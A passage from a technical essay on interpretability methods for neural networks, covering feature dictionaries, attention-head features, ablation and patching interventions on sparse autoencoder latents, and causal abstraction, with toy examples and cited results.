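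In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) locate a chosen feature in an attention head without using a dictionary. They average the products of query and key entries over cases where the feature matches, and subtract the average over cases where it doesn't. The main directions of the difference show where the head represents the feature. They applied this to heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct that pick out items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, including animals and fruits, took up a single direction. Swapping the components along these directions between two items moved attention from one item to the other much more than swapping random components did, although some attention stayed on the original item.

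This is good evidence that some real heads treat "animal" as a unit, as neuron A does. But the researchers chose the categories, and the method would not show whether the heads also read "dog" separately. Lee and colleagues point out that human-defined features may not match the model's units. When they trained a small head on two known variables, it split each variable into independent components if it had enough dimensions and mixed the two variables if it didn't.

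### Behaviours spread over several heads

All of this treats each attention head as one reader, but a single reader may span several heads. In preliminary work described in *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a kind of transcoder for attention layers in which several heads could move the same latent between positions. When they allowed only one head per latent, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active latents to reach the same error, and the latents were harder to interpret. They take this as evidence of attention superposition, in which a layer spreads its functions over several heads.

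They also looked for a natural size for these functions, since some attention behaviours move a single piece of information while others copy much of a vector. When they grouped latents that used the same mix of heads, the group sizes varied smoothly, with no sign of distinct small and large kinds. They had more difficulty describing why heads attend where they do. When each feature could compare only one query direction with one key direction, they couldn't reproduce attention patterns accurately with a reasonably small number of active features.

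The heads in Bushnaq and colleagues' example use the same pair of weight parts to attend to recent tokens, but their value matrices read different information. The subspaces these matrices read overlapped about as much as expected by chance, or slightly less. The same query part also works with a second key part, which responds to punctuation and other boundaries, to direct attention further back in the text. The effect of a query direction therefore depends on the key it is paired with.

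### One basis, several or none

One response is to give each reader its own basis. A neuron's basis is just its vector of input weights, so there is nothing to choose. An attention head's weights determine which subspace it reads, but not which directions in it are the features, because we can change the coordinates of queries and keys together without affecting any attention score. With separate bases, we would also need a rule for matching them before we could say that two heads use the same "dog" feature. If a behaviour is spread over several heads, we would first have to decide which heads form one reader.

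The shared basis that needs the fewest connections in total describes every component with the same features, and it is probably closest to what researchers mean by a model's features. But a small change in the network can change which basis that is. With 101 neurons of type A and 100 of type C, the parent-plus-child dictionary needs one fewer connection than the merged dictionary. If we remove two neurons of type A, the merged dictionary needs one fewer, although nearly all of the network's computation is unchanged. Lachapelle and colleagues' theorem rules out such near-ties only when the weights are varied and sparse in a way that no one has shown for a language model.

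The remaining option is to drop the basis and list the directions that the components read. For A, B and C, the list is $p$, $c$ and $p - c$. Each neuron needs only one entry, so there is no tie between bases to resolve. The rank-one parts in Bushnaq and colleagues' method form such a list, and a matrix can have more of these parts than dimensions. A list describes how the network uses its activations with the fewest assumptions. However, it could contain thousands of entries, and grouping similar ones to shorten it would again require choosing a criterion.

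A list also can't replace a dictionary for every purpose. B's and C's readings always add up to A's, because $c + (p - c) = p$, so changing one of the three changes at least one other. The list therefore doesn't define how to remove "animal" from a dog's activation vector and leave the rest as it was.

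## What interventions can settle

Removing "animal" from a dog's activation vector is an example of an intervention, in which a researcher changes the vector partway through the network and lets the remaining layers run on the result. Ablation sets a latent's activation to zero, scaling multiplies it by some factor, and patching replaces it with its value on another input. Changing latent $i$ from $z_i$ to $z_i'$ gives the vector

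$$x' = x + (z_i' - z_i)\,d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's direction. Anything the dictionary failed to reconstruct stays in place.

When two dictionaries reconstruct the same activation $x$, later layers receive the same input, so their computation can't distinguish the dictionaries. An intervention replaces $x$ with an edited vector $x'$, which may be one that no text produces. In that case, the network's response to $x'$ is new information. Researchers may also choose different edits depending on which dictionary they use.

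### A dog without the animal

The table shows what happens to a dog's vector, $p + c$, when we ablate each latent.

| Latent removed | Result | Does it occur in the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Parent in $\{p, c\}$ | $c$ | no |
| Child in $\{p, c\}$ | $p$ | yes, on a cat |
| Parent in $\{p, m\}$ | $p + c$ | yes, since this latent was already silent |
| Merged latent in $\{p, m\}$ | $0$ | yes, when there is no animal |

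Only the first edit produces a state that doesn't occur in the data. The merged dictionary has no single latent for that edit and can't represent $c$ alone without a negative activation.

The response to $c$ alone can reveal differences between layers that behave identically on all the data. Each layer below has two neurons.

| Neurons | Output on a cat | Output on a dog | Output on $c$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
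| $\mathrm{ReLU}(p \cdot x)$ writes $p$; $\mathrm{ReLU}(c \cdot x)$ writes $c$ | $p$ | $p + c$ | $c$ |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}((p - c) \cdot x)$ writes $p$; $\mathrm{ReLU}(c \cdot x)$ writes $p + c$ | $p$ | $p + c$ | $p + c$ |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(p \cdot x)$ writes $p$; $\mathrm{ReLU}((p + c) \cdot x - 1)$ writes $c$ | $p$ | $p + c$ | $0$ |

An output of $c$ suggests that the layer handles parent and child separately. An output of $p + c$ suggests that the dog component alone triggers both, as in the merged dictionary. An output of zero suggests that the dog neuron reaches its threshold only with the animal component present. Neither dictionary includes this dependence.

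### Responses that the network never normally uses

These conclusions are tentative, because nothing in training determined how the layer should respond to $c$ alone. For example, the first layer could have a third neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2(c - p) \cdot x - 1)$, which writes $p$. This neuron outputs 0 on all three inputs in the data, but it outputs 1 on $c$ alone, so the layer returns $p + c$, just as the second layer does. A researcher would conclude that the layer merges parent and child, although it processes them separately on every input in the data.

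In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in which adding the average difference between two classes to a vector from one class flips the network's decision to the other. For one of the two vectors they test, the whole effect comes from a neuron that is inactive on every natural input, which they call a hidden pathway. The flip disappears when they move the edited vector back into the range of natural vectors for the target class. They also find that three common methods, including sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstruction, shift activations away from their natural distribution. This shift is often harmless, for instance when it is in directions that don't affect later layers.

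Patching can produce an unnatural vector even when every value it inserts is natural. Grant and colleagues proved that swapping single coordinates between natural vectors eventually produces an unnatural one, unless the natural vectors fill a box aligned with the coordinates. With two latents that are each on or off, such a box has four corners, but our data have only three vectors. Patching can therefore produce the missing corner, which is $c$ for the parent-plus-child dictionary and $p + m = 2p + c$ for the merged one.

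Grant and colleagues reduce the problem by training the method to keep edited vectors close to the average of natural vectors that have the intended values. On an artificial task, this cut a measure of the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy. The training can't help when the intended values never occur together, as with a dog that isn't an animal, because there are no natural vectors to average.

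A smaller edit is sometimes safer. If the edit only slightly reduces "animal" in the dog, giving $0.9p + c$, the extra neuron stays inactive, and the first two layers still differ in the way that Jacobian matching detects. But a weak response to a small edit is poor evidence that later layers ignore a direction, because later activations can barely respond until a perturbation is large enough. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) studies these plateaus.

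### Do networks respond to SAE latents?

Jack Lindsey reported an early test in Anthropic's April 2024 *Circuits Updates*. Lindsey trained an SAE on the activations after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. On inputs where each latent fired, Lindsey zeroed or doubled its activation and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose. As controls, Lindsey changed the layer's activations by the same amount in other ways. The model responded to the latents significantly more than expected by chance. Lindsey called the results preliminary.

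Lindsey added a stronger control than random directions, because many random directions may hardly matter to the model, whereas SAE directions probably lie where activations vary most. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that a random direction may do too much damage because it points away from anything the model normally represents. Its alternative control is the directions of 20 other latents from the same SAE. This is a fairer test of whether one latent has a special effect, but it can't show whether the SAE's latents as a group are the right units.

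Newer tests often find specific effects. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied latents that fire on only one token, so the expected effect of removing one is clear. Removing such a latent lowered the model's score for that token in 178 of 208 layer conditions. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) tested latents selected for tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. Removing these latents lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type. The controls removed equal numbers of latents that fired about as often and as strongly.

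Other results are less favourable. Cho and colleagues found that the effect depended more on the family of SAEs than on scale within a family. With one family, the token returned to within twice its original rank 96–98% of the time, so other parts of the activation vector could apparently make up for the missing latent. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that removing the most active latents in a network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes did no more damage than removing random ones.

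The result also depends on how researchers "remove" a latent. Some set its activation to its average instead of zero. The reader with $w \cdot p = 2$ and $w \cdot c = 3$ outputs 5 on a dog.

| Parent latent | Average activation | Output after setting it to zero | Output after setting it to its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In $\{p, c\}$ | 0.25 | 3 | 3.5 |
| In $\{p, m\}$ | 0.20 | 5 | 5.4 |

In the merged dictionary, the parent latent has no effect on dogs by the first method and a small positive effect by the second. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared a probe at the last token with ablations in language models and found a related difference. In 213 of 548 cases with a measurable effect under zero-ablation, the latent never fired at the last token, so the probe missed its effect. Averaging changes the last token too and produced no such cases.

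A strong response doesn't make a direction a unit of the network's computation, either. Among steps of equal length, the reader above responds most strongly to one along its own direction, $2p + 3c$, which is in neither dictionary.

We could instead require a latent to have a specific effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures this in toy models whose features are known. It defines ablation specificity as the change in the target feature divided by the average change in the others. If the true features are $p$ and $c$, removing the child latent from a dog changes only $c$, while removing the merged latent changes both equally, giving a ratio of 1. But if the true features are $p$ and $m$, removing the child latent turns one unit of $m$ into one unit of $p$, so its ratio is 1. The test therefore gives the higher score to whichever dictionary we assumed was correct.

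### A task with known variables

For some tasks, earlier research provides a plausible answer key. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 Small must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model tracks the two names and which of them comes first. For each value of these three variables, they computed a direction by averaging the activations on sentences with that value and subtracting the overall average. They compared SAEs with this supervised dictionary in three ways:

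- **Sufficiency.** Does the model still do the task if we replace its activations with the dictionary's reconstructions?
- **Necessity.** Does it fail if we keep only the average activation and what the dictionary left out?
- **Control.** Can we edit one variable and get the same answer as if the sentence itself had been different?

Ordinary SAEs trained on the task's sentences did well on the first two tests but were much worse than the supervised dictionary at control. Gated and TopK SAEs were competitive with the dictionary, especially when the researchers could choose the latents that worked best for each edit. SAEs trained on general text did worse.

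Successful edits alone don't show that a dictionary separates the variables. An SAE with one latent for every combination of names and order could make any edit by replacing its single active latent. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. That measure can distinguish our two dictionaries. With the parent-plus-child dictionary, turning a dog into a cat removes $c$, which is half of the reconstruction by their measure. With the merged dictionary, the same edit removes the whole reconstruction and adds $p$. Both edits give exactly the right vector, so the preference for $\{p, c\}$ comes from the added requirement that edits be small.

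Makelov and colleagues chose the variables, and deliberately allowed an SAE to represent them with different latents. The names and their order can vary independently, so every edit they make corresponds to a real sentence, unlike an edit that removes "animal" from the representation of a dog. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random dictionaries could match trained ones at causal editing, so a dictionary can pass an edit test without having the right directions.

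### Many explanations can pass

In causal abstraction, researchers start from a proposed algorithm instead of a dictionary of features. They look for a part of the activations that behaves like one of the algorithm's variables, swap that part between two inputs, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether interventions give a unique answer in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that still gave perfect answers when they removed the rest of the network. On average, each circuit could be consistently interpreted as a set of logic gates in 535.8 ways. They also tested only two algorithms by swapping activations between inputs,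 and found 159 perfect ways to map them onto the network, including some for each algorithm.

The larger counts are weaker evidence against a single correct explanation than they look, because the 85 circuits must overlap heavily in a network with only six hidden neurons, and the interpretations only had to fit the neurons' activations. The 159 mappings are stronger evidence because they passed every swap. The median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700 as each hidden layer grew from two to five neurons. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that classified handwritten zeros and ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not generally leave a single explanation.

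The number of explanations also depends on which maps we allow between activations and variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any invertible map is allowed, any algorithm that solves the task fits any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. Roughly, if every input has its own activation vector, a flexible enough map can identify the inputs, compute the algorithm's answer, and select activations that produce it. In practice, such maps reached 100% accuracy on indirect object identification even in language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

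One reply is to allow only linear maps. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, these fitted well only as the model learned the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that no one had yet found a causal variable that a pretrained language model stores nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks can use nonlinear representations. Another reply is to test maps on new data. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear map failed on names that were not in its training data, which suggests that it had partly memorised the answers.

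If we allow only linear maps, both of our dictionaries still qualify, since an invertible matrix turns one into the other. Allowing only rotations would exclude $\{p, m\}$, because its directions aren't perpendicular, but the model's predictions don't determine which angles are right. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) describes a stricter option, constructive abstraction, which gives each variable of the algorithm a separate group of the network's variables. This works naturally with neurons, but in the residual stream we would first have to choose the coordinates.

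### False variables from linear maps

Linear maps can even find variables that the network doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, ask whether the gender of a sentence's subject could appear to control whether the next verb is singular or plural. Let $d$ be a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects, with component $g$, and let $s$ be a direction that controls the verb, with component $n$. The same vector has two exact descriptions:

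$$g\,d + n\,s = g\,(d + s) + (n - g)\,s.$$

In the second, changing $g$ while holding $n - g$ fixed also moves the vector along $s$, so the edit changes the verb even though the model never uses gender to choose the verb. The merged dictionary comes from the same regrouping, since its latent for $m$ detects $c$ but also adds $p$. But dogs do have both components, so adding $m$ to an input without an animal gives a natural vector.

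Sutter and colleagues found such a false variable in Pythia-1B and another in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, a linear map seemed to locate the variable for carrying a one in two-digit addition. Swapping it changed the answers as predicted, but removing the two-dimensional subspace the map used lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random subspaces left accuracy at about 99.1%. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have compensated for the loss, but the result is good evidence that addition doesn't normally depend on this subspace. A successful swap shows that an edit is enough to change the answer, but it doesn't show that the model needs the edited part to produce it.

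### From preserving behaviour to explaining it

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six levels of claim about features. The last column applies these levels to our two dictionaries.

| Level | What the claim requires | Parent-plus-child and merged dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activations contain some information about the feature | Both meet it |
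| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder can read the feature accurately | Both meet it |
| 3. Identification | The data determine the feature's direction, up to order, sign and scale | The activations fit both |
| 4. Functional substitution | Replacing the activations with the reconstruction preserves behaviour | Both meet it |
| 5. Causal deployment | Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Both can turn a cat into a dog, but the pathway needs a separate test |
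| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts responses to changes that it was not fitted to | They can differ, for example on $0.9p + c$ |

A dictionary can reach level 4 without reaching level 3, so the levels aren't strictly cumulative. Output-trained SAEs provide evidence for level 4, as does Makelov and colleagues' sufficiency test. Scaling a latent provides some evidence for level 5, but a change in the loss doesn't show which pathway caused it. The removal tests on weight parts come closer to level 6, because they check many combinations of changes. The false carry variable passed the swap tests, but the explanation based on it wrongly implied that addition would be less accurate without it.

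Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that what researchers can identify depends on the variations available to them. If sentiment and topic always change together, for example, no method can separate them without further assumptions. Given a varied enough set of text pairs that each differ in a few concepts, researchers can identify the concepts that change, up to order and scale.

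Such pairs avoid unnatural activations, but researchers still have to choose them. Suppose we prefer the dictionary in which fewer latents change between the two texts in a pair. Replacing "cat" with "dog" changes one latent in $\{p, c\}$ and two in $\{p, m\}$. Replacing "chair" with "dog" changes two in $\{p, c\}$ and one in $\{p, m\}$. Replacing "chair" with "cat" changes one in each. This rule therefore favors the parent-plus-child dictionary if cat–dog pairs are more common than chair–dog pairs, and the merged dictionary if they are less common.
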